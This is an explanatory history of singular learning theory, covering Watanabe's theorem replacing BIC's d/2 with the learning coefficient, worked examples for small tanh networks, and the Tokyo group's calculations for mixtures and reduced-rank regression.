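# The history of singular learning theory, from Watanabe's statistics to AI safety research

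## What classical statistics could not say about neural networks

Singular learning theory is a branch of Bayesian statistics that uses algebraic geometry to work out how models with redundant parameters learn from data. Neural networks are the best-known example. Twentieth-century large-sample theory does not cover them, because it assumes that each setting of a model's parameters gives a different distribution. Sumio Watanabe, who worked on neural networks at the Japanese company Ricoh in the early 1990s, founded singular learning theory in the late 1990s. Applied Bayesian statisticians and algebraic statisticians each adopted part of it, but most machine-learning theorists overlooked it. Since about 2022, AI safety researchers have also adopted it.

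The theory starts from ordinary Bayesian definitions. A parametric model is a family of probability distributions p(x|w), one for each value of w, a list of d numbers. The normal distributions with unknown mean and variance form a model with d = 2. A neural network becomes a model if we assume that the observed output is the network's output plus random noise, and its d can be in the billions. For n independent observations X₁, …, Xₙ, the likelihood of w is the product p(X₁|w)···p(Xₙ|w), which is the probability of the data given w. The prior φ(w) is a distribution over parameters that expresses what seemed plausible before the data came in. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling the result to total one gives the posterior. Bayesian predictions for new data average p(x|w) over the posterior.

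The free energy of the model is

Fₙ = −log ∫ p(X₁|w)···p(Xₙ|w) φ(w) dw,

which is minus the logarithm of the probability that model and prior together gave to the data before any fitting. A Bayesian who has to choose between two models prefers the one with the lower free energy. (Older papers call it stochastic complexity.) The generalization error is the gap between the true distribution q and the averaged prediction. Its unit of measurement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over fresh data of log q(x) minus the logarithm of the predicted probability.

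Watanabe (2022) points out in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* that the expected increase in free energy from one more observation equals the expected generalization error plus a constant that does not depend on the model. So if the free energy contains a term C log n, the generalization error should shrink like C/n. The coefficient C therefore matters for both model choice and prediction, and most of the theory's history is about it.

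### Half a log n per parameter

In *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012), Watanabe calls a model regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. A model that fails either condition is singular. For a model with d parameters, the Fisher information matrix is the d × d matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the average product of the derivatives of log p(x|w) with respect to wᵢ and wⱼ. It records how fast the distribution changes as each parameter moves. If the matrix is positive definite, it has an inverse, and a small step in any direction changes the distribution enough to show up at second order.

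Suppose the model is regular and some parameter w₀ gives exactly the true distribution. Write K(w) for the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth to p(x|w). Near w₀ it has the shape of a bowl, K(w) ≈ ½(w − w₀)ᵀ I (w − w₀), where I is the Fisher information matrix at w₀. With n observations the likelihood of w falls off, relative to that of w₀, roughly like e^(−nK(w)). The posterior therefore approaches a normal distribution with a width of order 1/√n in each of the d directions. It occupies a region whose volume is of order n^(−d/2), and minus the logarithm of that volume is (d/2) log n. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, writes out the result:

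Fₙ = nSₙ + (d/2) log n + a bounded remainder.

Here nSₙ is the true distribution's score on the same data. The second term is the penalty for not knowing w₀ in advance.

Gideon Schwarz turned this into a working tool in 1978. His Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds (d/2) log n to minus the log-likelihood of the best-fitting parameter, so statisticians can compare models without computing an integral. At n = 1,000, log n is about 6.9, so a further parameter improves the score only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than about 3.5. Hirotugu Akaike's 1974 criterion, AIC, estimates prediction error instead and penalizes each parameter by one unit of log-likelihood, whatever the sample size. Regular models also have an expected generalization error of about d/(2n). All of these results measure a model's complexity by its number of parameters, and their derivations all assume that minus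 the log-likelihood is shaped like a bowl around its minimum.

### A network with two parameters

The smallest network with a hidden unit is f(x) = a·tanh(bx), where tanh is an S-shaped curve through zero. We assume standard normal noise on the output. If the true function is f = 0, the data are only noise, and the network matches the truth whenever either a or b is 0, whatever the value of the other parameter. The true parameters are therefore the solutions of ab = 0, which form two lines that cross at the origin. *Singularities Affect Dynamics of Learning in Neuromanifolds* (Amari, Park and Ozeki, 2006) uses the same example with a vector of inputs.

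The Fisher information matrix of this model comes from the derivatives of f with respect to a and b, which are tanh(bx) and a·x·(1 − tanh²(bx)). The first is zero for every x on the line b = 0, and the second is zero for every x on the line a = 0. The matrix therefore has a row and a column of zeros at every true parameter, so it has no inverse there. Where the two lines cross, all four entries are zero. The Cramér–Rao theorem does not apply, because it uses the inverse to set the smallest error an unbiased estimator can have. The derivation of BIC also fails, because its Gaussian integral would require dividing by zero. The posterior spreads along both lines instead of concentrating at a point.

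When the truth lies off the cross, the classical theory holds again for large n. The parameters (a, b) and (−a, −b) still give the same function there, but two separate bowl-shaped minima do little harm. A zero truth still matters, even if nobody fits a network to pure noise, because it stands for a very common situation. Choosing the number of hidden units means comparing models, some of which have more units than the truth requires, and in those models the parameters of the surplus units lie on the same kind of set as the cross. A mixture of two normal distributions behaves the same way when the data come from only one. *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* (2025) lists neural networks and mixtures as singular families, along with reduced rank regression and latent tree models, and traces most such families to latent variables, the quantities in a model that nobody observes.

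### Counting by volume

A tempting repair is to notice that along each line only one of the two parameters matters, and to charge for one parameter instead of two. That is nearly right, but it misses what happens at the crossing. A better method, easy to state with hindsight, is to stop counting directions and measure volume. Let v(ε) be the prior mass of all parameters with K(w) ≤ ε, that is, the share of the prior that fits the truth to within ε. For models given by analytic functions (those that equal their own power series) and a smooth, positive prior, Levine gives its behaviour as ε goes to zero:

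v(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log(1/ε))^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. Geometers call λ the real log canonical threshold. In a regular model, the set where K ≤ ε is an ellipsoid with radii of order √ε and volume of order ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2 and m = 1.

For the two-parameter network, K equals a²b² times a factor that stays between two positive constants and does not affect λ or m. Levine works out K = a²b² on the square where both parameters run from −1 to 1. The region where |ab| ≤ √ε has area 4√ε·(1 + ½ log(1/ε)), so λ = ½ and m = 2, whereas counting parameters would give λ = d/2 = 1. With a uniform prior and ε = 0.0001, about 5.6% of the square fits the truth to within ε, compared with about 0.008% for the regular bowl a² + b², some 700 times less.

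Volume matters because n observations cannot reliably distinguish the truth from parameters whose divergence is below about 1/n. Setting ε = 1/n and taking −log v gives λ log n − (m − 1) log log n, which reduces to the classical (d/2) log n when the model is regular. This argument is heuristic because real data fluctuate around K. Watanabe's theorem established the result for the free energy itself.

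If the truth is in the model and the prior is positive around w₀, λ is at most d/2. K is zero at w₀ and never negative, so near w₀ it is at most a constant multiple of the squared distance from w₀. The set K ≤ ε therefore contains a ball with a radius of order √ε, and its volume cannot shrink faster than ε^(d/2). Watanabe notes that Jeffreys' prior, which statisticians build from the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, violates the positivity condition because it is zero at the singularities, and that it gives λ ≥ d/2 in singular models. The claim that a singular model is simpler than its parameter count suggests therefore depends on using an ordinary positive prior as well as on the model.

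### Mixtures and perceptrons before 1998

Statisticians encountered the problem in mixture models long before neural networks. Amari and colleagues trace remarks on it to Harold Hotelling and Hermann Weyl in 1939. For mixtures, the practical question was how to test whether data come from one normal population or two. The usual tool is the likelihood ratio statistic, which is twice the gain in log-likelihood from allowing the larger model. Samuel Wilks had shown in 1938 that in regular models this statistic approaches a chi-squared distribution as the sample grows, so a statistician can look up how large a gain chance alone would produce.

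For mixtures, nobody knew which distribution to compare the likelihood ratio statistic with. Shi and Drton (2024), in *On universal inference in Gaussian mixture models*, recount the attempts to find one. In the early 1970s John Wolfe gave up Wilks's approximation because of simulation results and proposed a chi-squared distribution with doubled degrees of freedom. John Hartigan made a different guess in 1977, which Brian Everitt rejected in 1981 after more simulations. In 1985 Hartigan studied the mixture (1 − p)·N(0, 1) + p·N(t, 1), with data from N(0, 1) alone. The true parameters are those with p = 0 or t = 0, which form the same cross as in the network. He showed that a quadratic approximation to the statistic goes to infinity with n, and he conjectured that it does so at the rate log log n. Peter Bickel and Herman Chernoff proved the rate in 1993, and Xin Liu and Yongzhao Shao completed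 the proof for the statistic itself in 2004.

Kenji Fukumizu and Satoshi Kuriki explain the cause in a 2003 Japanese survey, *特異モデルにおける統計的推測* ("Statistical inference in singular models"). Each fixed value of t gives a test whose score is roughly standard normal, and values of t that lie far apart give nearly independent scores. Maximizing over t therefore takes the largest of many nearly independent scores, whose number grows without limit as n grows. This requires t to be unbounded. *Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings* (2022) reports the same log log n rate for mixtures of gamma distributions when their rate parameter is unbounded.

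The growth is extremely slow, with log log n rising from 1.9 at a thousand observations to 2.6 at a million. It is therefore unsurprising that simulation results kept appearing to fit one chi-squared distribution or another. Hartigan's result also left the Bayesian question open, because it concerns the single best-fitting parameter, whereas the free energy is an average over all parameters.

Work on this problem extended to neural networks at the end of the 1980s. Fukumizu and Watanabe both cite White's *Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (1989) for the difficulty with the information matrix. Amari and colleagues credit Katsuyuki Hagiwara, Naohiro Toda and Shiro Usui with noticing its effect on model selection. In 1993, the three tried to use AIC to choose the size of a layered network. It gave poor results, which they attributed to the singular structure of such networks.

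Watanabe was then still working with the classical criteria. In his 1993 conference paper, *An Optimization Method of Layered Neural Networks*, he replaced the count of non-zero weights in AIC and BIC with a smooth function, so that ordinary training could prune a network while fitting it. Starting from ten hidden units and using 1,000 samples from a known small network, the method recovered the true network with a penalty between those of AIC and BIC. Near the end, he briefly noted that if a network has more hidden units than it needs to represent the truth, the Fisher information matrix degenerates and one cannot derive AIC. His answer was that pruning never leaves such a network as its final result.

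Fukumizu, his colleague at Ricoh, worked out exactly when the matrix is singular. He sketched the proof in a 1995 conference paper, *Active Learning in Multilayer Perceptrons*, and published it in full in 1996. For a perceptron with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, the Fisher information matrix is singular if and only if some hidden unit is redundant, meaning that its output does not depend on its input, it has no effect on the network's output, or it duplicates another unit up to sign. Deleting such units makes the matrix invertible again without changing the function that the network computes, and Fukumizu built a training procedure that deleted them as it ran. Like Watanabe's pruning, this procedure avoided the singularities.

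Murata, Yoshizawa and Amari (1994), in *Network Information Criterion*, extended AIC in another direction, to networks that cannot express the true distribution. Shun-ichi Amari also originated the geometric view that all this work shared. His information geometry treats a family of distributions as a curved space and uses the Fisher information matrix to measure distances in it. Distances along the cross of the two-parameter network are zero, because moving along either line does not change the function. If all parameters that give the same function are treated as one point, the whole cross collapses to a point, and the space becomes separate pieces that touch only there. Amari's tools came from differential geometry, which requires a smooth space, and the space is not smooth at that point.

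Watanabe, who had thanked the members of Amari's seminar in his 1993 paper, presented *A generalized bayesian framework for neural networks with singular fisher information matrices* in 1995. By then researchers knew where a layered network is singular and that AIC and BIC have no justification there. But nobody yet knew what coefficient of log n should replace d/2 for a network with more hidden units than necessary.

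## Watanabe's theorem on singular models, 1998 to 2001

In 1998, Watanabe identified the missing coefficient as the learning coefficient λ, the exponent that governs how fast the volume of nearly true parameters shrinks. He proved that λ replaces d/2 in the free energy of every model that meets a few technical conditions. The proof uses Mikio Sato's b-function and Heisuke Hironaka's resolution of singularities, from areas of pure mathematics that few statisticians had reason to study.

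### From wavelets to algebraic analysis

On his home page, Watanabe lists a physics degree from the University of Tokyo in 1982 and a master's degree in mathematical science from Kyoto University in 1984. Kyoto was then the centre of algebraic analysis, Sato's algebraic approach to differential equations. Watanabe joined Ricoh in 1987 and received a doctorate in engineering from Tokyo Institute of Technology in January 1993. He became an associate professor at Gifu University in 1995 and moved to Tokyo Institute of Technology in 1997, where he worked until he retired.

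The physics matters because Bayesian learning has the same formal structure as statistical mechanics. In *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, Watanabe (2024) matches minus the log-likelihood to the energy, the posterior to the equilibrium state, and the probability of the data to the partition function, whose logarithm gives the free energy. At Gifu, Watanabe and Fukumizu (1995), in *Probabilistic design of layered neural networks based on their unified framework*, had already treated networks as probability densities with parameters, the form this comparison requires.

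Watanabe made the discovery under a three-year grant of 2.1 million yen for a different subject, the representation of signals by adaptively chosen building blocks such as wavelets. In his grant report for fiscal 1997, he observed that choosing the blocks that best predict a noisy signal amounts to designing a non-regular statistical model, which was an unsolved problem, and he proposed a local free energy as the criterion. In the *1998 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report*, he stated that the b-function yields a rational number and a whole number that determine the estimation error of such models, and that for layered networks this error is far smaller than for regular models.

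Three Japanese publications from 1998 belong to this step. An October journal article studied layered models under Bayesian estimation, and Watanabe later cited it for the fact that their posterior does not approach a normal distribution. The other two, a technical report and a symposium paper, have algebraic analysis and Sato's b-function in their titles. In the *1999 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report*, Watanabe described the work as a development of Amari's information geometry, reached by asking what lies behind a metric that degenerates.

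Watanabe quickly followed with English versions. *Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation* (1999) announced a rigorous proof and a way to calculate the two numbers by resolution of singularities. *Algebraic Analysis for Non-regular Learning Machines*, a seven-page paper for the 1999 NIPS conference on neural networks, gave the assumptions, an outline of the proof and a worked example of a network. *Algebraic Information Geometry for Learning Machines with Singularities*, presented at the following year's conference, examined how the result depends on the prior. *Algebraic Analysis for Nonidentifiable Learning Machines* (2001), a 35-page article in *Neural Computation*, presented the theory at full length.

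In his grant report for fiscal 2000, Watanabe stressed that he had originated the research himself and had not imported it from abroad. That is fair for the link to statistics, but the mathematics was older. Michael Atiyah had used Hironaka's theorem in 1970 on the kind of integral that Watanabe needed. Watanabe recognized that this integral controls Bayesian learning, and he proved that the result still holds when the data are random.

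### What the theorem states

Let K(w) again be the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth to p(x|w), and suppose that K is zero somewhere, so that the model contains the truth. Write L₀ for the smallest loss that any parameter achieves, where the loss of w is the average of −log p(x|w) over fresh data. Then

Fₙ = nL₀ + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term.

The 1999 papers prove this for the average of Fₙ over all data sets of size n. "Bounded" means that the last term stays between −C and C for some constant C, however large n becomes. For a single data set, the first term has to be nSₙ, the truth's score on those same data, because nSₙ differs from nL₀ by an amount of order √n, which grows faster than the logarithmic terms.

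The coefficient λ is always a positive rational number, and m is a whole number between 1 and d.

### Removing the randomness

The free energy involves the observed data, whereas λ describes the average function K. Watanabe's first task was to show that replacing one by the other costs only a bounded amount. Let Kₙ(w) be the sample version of K(w), the average of log q(Xᵢ)/p(Xᵢ|w) over the n observations. Set

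Z(n) = ∫ e^(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw.

One direction is easy. Jensen's inequality shows that the average free energy, after we subtract nL₀, is at most −log Z(n).

The lower bound requires control over the fluctuations of Kₙ around K. Watanabe defined A as the largest value of √n |K − Kₙ| / √K over all w, so nKₙ ≥ nK − A√(nK). Since a product of two numbers is at most half the sum of their squares, nKₙ ≥ ½(nK − A²). The average free energy is therefore at least −log Z(n/2) minus half the average of A². Halving n changes λ log n only by the constant λ log 2, so the two bounds agree up to a constant, provided that A² has a finite average.

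That proviso needs care because the fluctuation and √K are both zero at a true parameter, so their ratio is 0/0. Watanabe expanded the log-likelihood ratio near such a parameter as a finite sum of terms gⱼ(w)fⱼ(x, w), in which each gⱼ vanishes at the true parameter and the fⱼ are linearly independent there. The squared fluctuation is then at most the sum of the gⱼ² times a quantity whose average stays bounded, and K is at least a constant times the same sum. The sum cancels when the first bound is divided by the second, so the average of the squared ratio stays bounded. This argument is unnecessary in a regular model, where a quadratic approximation is enough.

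### Reading λ from a pole

What remains is an integral with no randomness in it. Write v(t), as before, for the share of the prior with K(w) ≤ t, and v′(t) for its derivative, which physicists would call a density of states. The zeta function of the model is

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw,

with z a complex number. Grouping parameters by their value of K turns both integrals into integrals over t:

Z(n) = ∫ e^(−nt) v′(t) dt and ζ(z) = ∫ t^z v′(t) dt.

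Suppose that v′(t) behaves like t^(λ−1)·(log 1/t)^(m−1) as t goes to zero. On the interval from 0 to 1, this term contributes exactly (m − 1)!/(z + λ)^m to ζ(z). The zeta function therefore has a pole of order m at z = −λ, meaning that it becomes infinite there like the m-th power of 1/(z + λ). In the other integral, substituting t = s/n shows that the same term contributes about Γ(λ)·n^(−λ)·(log n)^(m−1), where Γ is the gamma function. The negative logarithm of this is λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a constant. Poles further to the left correspond to terms of v′ that vanish faster, and they affect only the remainder.

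The problem is to find the pole of ζ(z) nearest to zero. The formula for ζ(z) is guaranteed to converge only when z has a positive real part, but the poles lie at negative z. Finding them therefore requires extending the function to the left and showing that its only singularities there are poles.

Sato's b-function does this. For any analytic K there is a differential operator D and a polynomial b(z) such that

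D K^(z+1) = b(z) K^z.

For example, a regular model has a bowl-shaped K. If K is the sum of the squares of d parameters and D is the sum of the second derivatives, then b(z) = (2z + 2)(2z + d). In general, we replace K^z in the zeta function with D K^(z+1)/b(z) and integrate by parts, which moves the derivatives onto the smooth prior. The new integral contains K^(z+1) and converges one unit further to the left. Repeating the step extends ζ to the whole complex plane, with poles only where one of b(z), b(z + 1), b(z + 2) and so on is zero. Masaki Kashiwara had proved in 1976 that the zeros of b are negative rational numbers, so λ is rational.

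For the bowl, the zero at −d/2 gives the classical coefficient. The other zero, at −1, gives no pole, even though it is nearer to the origin when d is above 2. Statements that λ is simply read from a zero of b, such as Watanabe's in the abstract of *Algebraic analysis for neural network learning* (1999), therefore need some care. In *Log canonical threshold of Vandermonde matrix type singularities and learning theory*, Miki Aoyagi, a mathematician who later worked with Watanabe, distinguishes the threshold over the complex numbers from the one over the real numbers. According to Aoyagi, the largest zero of b determines the complex threshold, whereas statistical parameters are real.

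### Changing coordinates until the zero set is simple

The b-function shows that λ exists and is rational, but it is a poor way of calculating it. For that Watanabe turned to Hironaka's theorem of 1964. It provides new coordinates u, with w = g(u), in which K becomes a product of powers,

K(g(u)) = u₁^(2k₁) · u₂^(2k₂) ··· u_d^(2k_d),

and the prior times the Jacobian (the factor by which g stretches volume) becomes |u₁^(h₁) ··· u_d^(h_d)| times a positive function. The exponents are whole numbers, and some may be zero. One set of coordinates rarely covers everything, so the theorem supplies finitely many patches, each with its own exponents. However tangled the set of true parameters was, within a patch it consists of crossing coordinate planes.

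Once K is a product, the zeta function splits into integrals over single variables. The integral of u^(2kz+h) from 0 to 1 is 1/(2kz + h + 1), which has a pole at z = −(h + 1)/(2k). So λ is the smallest value of (h + 1)/(2k) over all coordinates and patches, and m is the largest number of coordinates that attain it in a single patch. Different resolutions of the same K give different exponents but always the same λ and m. Watanabe (2000), in *Mathematical Foundation for Redundant Statistical Estimation*, makes this invariance one of his main points, since a property of the model should not depend on how someone writes its parameters.

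Hironaka's coordinates come from repeated blow-ups. The simplest blow-up replaces the coordinates a and b with a and the ratio s = b/a, which turns the origin into a line of directions. Applied to the regular function a² + b², it gives a²(1 + s²) with Jacobian |a|. The factor 1 + s² is positive, so it does not affect λ. The exponents of a are 2k = 2 in the function and h = 1 in the Jacobian, so λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, which is d/2 for two parameters. Without the Jacobian, h would be 0 and λ would be ½.

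### The two-parameter network, worked in full

For the network a·tanh(bx) with the zero function as truth, a comparison lemma that Watanabe proved allows us to treat K as exactly a²b². No blow-up is necessary either, because a²b² is already a product of powers. With a uniform prior on the square where a and b run from −1 to 1,

ζ(z) = (∫₀¹ a^(2z) da)·(∫₀¹ b^(2z) db) = 1/(2z + 1)² = ¼ · 1/(z + ½)².

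This has a single pole, at −½, of order 2, so λ = ½ and m = 2. The exponents give the same values, since k = 1 and h = 0 for both a and b, and both coordinates attain (0 + 1)/2. Working back from the pole gives v′(t) = ¼·t^(−1/2)·log(1/t). Integrating this from 0 to ε gives the volume √ε·(1 + ½ log(1/ε)), which is the area found earlier divided by the area of the square.

The penalty in the free energy is then ½ log n − log log n. At n = 1,000 this is 3.45 − 1.93, or about 1.5, while BIC's penalty for two parameters is log n, or about 6.9. Taken at face value, the gap of 5.4 means BIC understates the probability of the data under this model by a factor of more than 200.

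The bounded term can also matter, because logarithms are small at realistic sample sizes. For this prior, the exact value of −log Z(n) at n = 1,000 is 2.1, compared with 7.1 for the regular bowl a² + b² on the same square. The bounded term shifts both figures, but most of the difference between them remains. At this sample size, the log log term removes more than half of what ½ log n alone would add.

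A crossing of two lines is about the easiest singularity there is. Watanabe's example in the 1999 NIPS paper has two hidden units, a·tanh(bx) + c·tanh(dx), where d is now a weight, and again the truth is zero. Expanding tanh shows that the output vanishes for every x exactly when ab + cd = 0 and ab³ + cd³ = 0, and K behaves like the sum of the squares of these two expressions. That sum is not a product of powers. After several blow-ups Watanabe arrived at the coordinates

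a = x, b = y³w − yzw, c = zwx, d = y,

where x, y, z and w are now just names for the new coordinates. Substituting them gives ab + cd = xy³w, and the other expression turns out to be a multiple of the same product. So K equals x²y⁶w² times a positive factor, and the Jacobian is |xy³w|. The coordinates x and w each give (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and y gives (3 + 1)/6 = 2/3. Hence λ = 2/3 and m = 1 for a model with four parameters, where the classical value would be 2. At n = 1,000 the penalty is 4.6 instead of BIC's 13.8.

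The 2/3 comes from parameters near y = 0, where both input weights, b and d, are zero. There each unit is almost linear in x, so the two can cancel each other, leaving only a remainder of third order in the weights. For typical a and c, a parameter fits to within ε if ab + cd is within about √ε of zero and b is within about ε^(1/6), a far looser requirement. The exponents 1/2 and 1/6 add up to 2/3. A low learning coefficient can therefore come from flatness as well as from crossings.

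### A prior that vanishes at the singularities

All of these values assume a prior that is positive at the true parameters. Jeffreys' prior, which many Bayesians favour because it does not depend on the choice of coordinates, is zero there. Watanabe proved in the 2000 NIPS paper that λ is then at least d/2. For perceptrons with one hidden layer that contain the true distribution, he proved that this prior gives λ = d/2 and m = 1, so the free energy has the same form as BIC even though the Fisher information matrix is singular.

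In the two-parameter network, for example, the determinant of the Fisher information matrix behaves like a²b⁶ near the origin, so the prior density, which is proportional to its square root, behaves like |a|·|b|³. The exponents h are now 1 and 3 instead of 0 and 0, while K is still a²b². The ratios become (1 + 1)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which gives λ = 1 and m = 1. With the same network and the same true distribution, the penalty at n = 1,000 rises from 1.5 back to 6.9.

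Singular models look simple in this theory only because ordinary priors put so much mass near their redundant parameters. This helps with prediction, since a smaller λ means a smaller expected error, but it makes it harder to decide how many hidden units the truth has. For example, if the truth is zero, and the two-parameter network and the empty model that always outputs zero are equally probable beforehand, the leading terms at n = 1,000 give odds of only about 4.6 to 1 for the empty model under the positive prior, compared with 1,000 to 1 under Jeffreys' prior.

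Watanabe concluded in 2000 that Jeffreys' prior is useful for model selection but not for generalization. He soon revised this. According to the final report of his 2000–2002 grant, Jeffreys' prior is better for both purposes when one is choosing among models and some model of finite size contains the truth, but unsuitable if none does. Neural networks applied to real data are usually in the second situation.

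### Assumptions and unfinished work

The 1999 proof requires the prior to be smooth and to vanish outside a bounded region, which excludes a normal prior on the weights and the unbounded parameter behind Hartigan's log log n. The log-likelihood must also be an analytic function of the parameters. This holds for networks with tanh units but not for those with rectified linear units, which later became standard in deep learning, because the rectified linear function has a corner at zero. A third condition, on how far the power series converge, holds automatically when the data are bounded. Watanabe noted that the upper bound on the free energy does not need the conditions on the prior or on convergence. The conclusion that BIC over-penalizes singular models therefore holds more generally than the full theorem.

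The theorem also assumed that the model contained the true distribution. The 2000 NIPS paper gives an upper bound on the free energy for perceptrons that do not meet this assumption. Watanabe later removed the assumption from the main theorem.

Even where the assumptions hold, the result for prediction was incomplete. The expected generalization error is the increase in average free energy from n to n + 1 observations, minus L₀, which suggests λ/n − (m − 1)/(n log n). For the two-parameter network at n = 1,000, that is about 0.00036, compared with 0.001 for a regular model with two parameters. But a bounded term in the free energy can change by more than λ/n from one n to the next. Watanabe therefore claimed in the early papers only that if the error has an expansion of this kind, these must be its terms. The fiscal 2000 report listed a rigorous derivation as future work. Watanabe (2006)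 was able to state in *Singularities in Learning Theory* that the remainder converges to a limiting random variable and that, under a further condition on the tails of the log-likelihood, n times the expected generalization error tends to λ.

Another worry is that λ changes abruptly. If the truth is a·tanh(bx) with ab = 0.01, the true parameters are off the cross, and the classical coefficient applies once n is large enough. But the divergence between this truth and the zero function is of order 0.0001, so nobody could tell them apart with a few thousand observations. *Learning Coefficients of Layered Models When the True Distribution Mismatches the Singularities* (2003) addressed this problem. Watanabe's 2002 results had already covered truths that approach a singularity as n grows, and he reported that singularities can improve prediction in that case too.

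The theorem also keeps the model fixed as n goes to infinity and gives no estimate of C. It therefore cannot be used to work out how many observations are enough for a network with millions of parameters, and in 2024 Watanabe still described the large-scale limit of such models as an open problem. The theorem does not cover a network trained to a single best-fitting parameter, because it concerns averages over the posterior. Watanabe's summary of the first grant, *Solvable Models of Finite Multi-resolution Analysis*, lists the theory of maximum likelihood as future work.

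The most immediate difficulty was computing λ for models that people use. Hironaka's procedure always finishes, but the number of patches grows quickly, and even the two-unit network required some ingenuity. Watanabe admitted that a complete resolution is not easy to find in general, but pointed out that an incomplete one still helps, because any pole it reveals gives an upper bound on λ. He used such bounds to show that each surplus hidden unit in a perceptron with M inputs and N outputs adds to λ at most half the smaller of M + 1 and N, whereas the classical count would add half of M + N + 1. Finding exact values for concrete models was first on his list of tasks for 2001.

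## The Tokyo group's calculations for mixtures and networks

Watanabe's theorem reduced finding the penalty for a singular model to a geometry problem, which had to be solved separately for each model. From about 2001 he worked on these problems at Tokyo Institute of Technology with a few younger researchers. Keisuke Yamazaki worked on mixtures and other models with latent variables, while Miki Aoyagi carried out most of the complete resolutions. The group found λ for every case of reduced-rank regression, but for most other models it found only upper bounds, at least at first.

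The effort received little public funding. Watanabe's entry in the researcher database of Japan's National Institute of Informatics, *Watanabe Sumio*, lists seven public grants that he led between 1997 and 2023, plus one led by Yoshiyuki Kabashima. KAKEN, the national database of such grants, records ¥3.9 million for 2000–2002, most of it in the first year. KAKEN's *Establishment of Algebraic Geometrical Methods in Statistical Learning Theory* records ¥2.9 million for 2003–2006, with Yamazaki as co-investigator. With the earlier grant on wavelets, the total is ¥8.9 million over ten years, or less than $100,000.

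### Reduced-rank regression

Reduced-rank regression predicts N outputs from M inputs through H hidden quantities. The model is y = BAx + noise, where A is an H × M matrix and B is an N × H matrix. It is a two-layer neural network without the nonlinear function. The true matrix has some rank r, and a statistician has to choose H without knowing r. The model is singular even when H equals r, because for any invertible H × H matrix G, BG⁻¹ and GA give the same product as B and A. When H exceeds r, the set of true parameters also crosses itself.

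Kazuho Watanabe and Sumio Watanabe published upper bounds on λ for this model in 2003. Two years later Aoyagi and Watanabe (2005), in *Stochastic Complexities of Reduced Rank Regression in Bayesian Estimation*, gave the exact value for every M, N, H and r. Aoyagi (2010), in *Log canonical threshold and singularities in learning theory*, restates the theorem. Its main case requires N + r ≤ M + H, M + r ≤ N + H and H + r ≤ M + N, and the published formula then rearranges to

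λ = MN/2 − (M + N − H − r)²/8,

with m = 1, provided that M + N + H + r is even. If that sum is odd, λ is larger by 1/8 and m = 2. Outside the main case m is always 1. If H + r exceeds M + N, then λ = MN/2. If M + H is less than N + r, then λ = (HM − Hr + Nr)/2, and exchanging M and N gives the value when N + H is less than M + r.

The first term, MN/2, is the classical coefficient for ordinary linear regression with an unrestricted N × M matrix. The squared term is the reduction due to having few hidden units and a low true rank. With 4 inputs, 4 outputs, 3 hidden units and true rank 1, the formula gives 8 − 16/8 = 6. The model has 24 parameters, so the BIC coefficient would be 12. At n = 1,000, the penalty is about 41, compared with 83 under BIC.

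Part of this saving comes from the redundancy due to G, not from singularities. A 4 × 4 matrix of rank 3 has only 15 degrees of freedom, so a statistician who removed that redundancy would already use 7.5 instead of 12. The further drop to 6 occurs because the truth has rank 1 and lies on the singular part of the model. If the truth had rank 3, λ would be 7.5.

With the number of inputs and outputs fixed at 4 and the true rank at 1, adding hidden units has this effect:

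| Hidden units | Parameters | Half the parameters | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 24 | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 32 | 16 | 7 | 2 |
| 5 | 40 | 20 | 7.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 48 | 24 | 8 | 2 |
| 7 | 56 | 28 | 8 | 1 |

Beyond six hidden units λ stays at 8, since the network can never compute more than a 4 × 4 matrix.

### Why blowing up works for matrices

The example with three hidden units is small enough to resolve by hand. K is comparable to the sum of the squared entries of BA − B₀A₀, where B₀A₀ is the true matrix. Two rules from Aoyagi's survey simplify this sum. If K is a sum of functions that share no variables, their learning coefficients add. If K is a sum of squares f₁² + f₂² + …, we can replace the list of f's with any other list that generates the same ideal. Two lists generate the same ideal when each function in either list is a combination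 of the functions in the other, with analytic coefficients.

We first split off the part of the network that fits the truth. A 4 × 4 matrix of rank 1 has 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 degrees of freedom, and in suitable coordinates these give seven squares, each of which contributes ½ to λ. Five more parameters don't affect K because they only re-express the hidden layer. The remaining twelve form a 3 × 2 matrix C and a 2 × 3 matrix D, which enter K through ‖CD‖², the sum of the squared entries of CD. So λ is 3.5 plus the learning coefficient of ‖CD‖².

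Next we blow up D = 0 by writing D = vD′, where one entry of D′ is 1. Every entry of CD is linear in D, so v² comes out as a common factor. D has six entries, which makes the Jacobian |v|⁵, and the ratio for v is (5 + 1)/2 = 3. The entry 1 then lets us clear its row and column, as in Gaussian elimination. What is left is

v²(‖c‖² + ‖C₂D₂‖²),

where c has three coordinates, C₂ is a single column and D₂ is a single row of two entries. The product C₂D₂ is the original problem with one hidden unit fewer.

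Blowing up c and D₂ together factors out another square, this time with five coordinates and a ratio of 5/2. One patch needs a final blow-up of six coordinates, with a ratio of 3. The smallest of these ratios is 5/2, so λ = 3.5 + 2.5 = 6, which agrees with the theorem.

A computer can do this for one fixed polynomial. Doing it for all matrix sizes at once is harder, but it was possible here because each blow-up leaves a smaller problem of the same kind.

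### Mixtures, where bounds came first

Yamazaki and Watanabe (2003), in *Singularities in mixture models and upper bounds of stochastic complexity*, took up mixtures without a complete resolution, and used the upper bounds on λ that a partial one provides. According to KAKEN's *2003 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report*, the group obtained such bounds for normal mixtures, Bayesian networks and hidden Markov models that year, and they were enough to show that these models predict better than regular models under Bayesian estimation. (Outside Japan, Dmitry Rusakov and Dan Geiger were working out values for naive Bayesian networks.)

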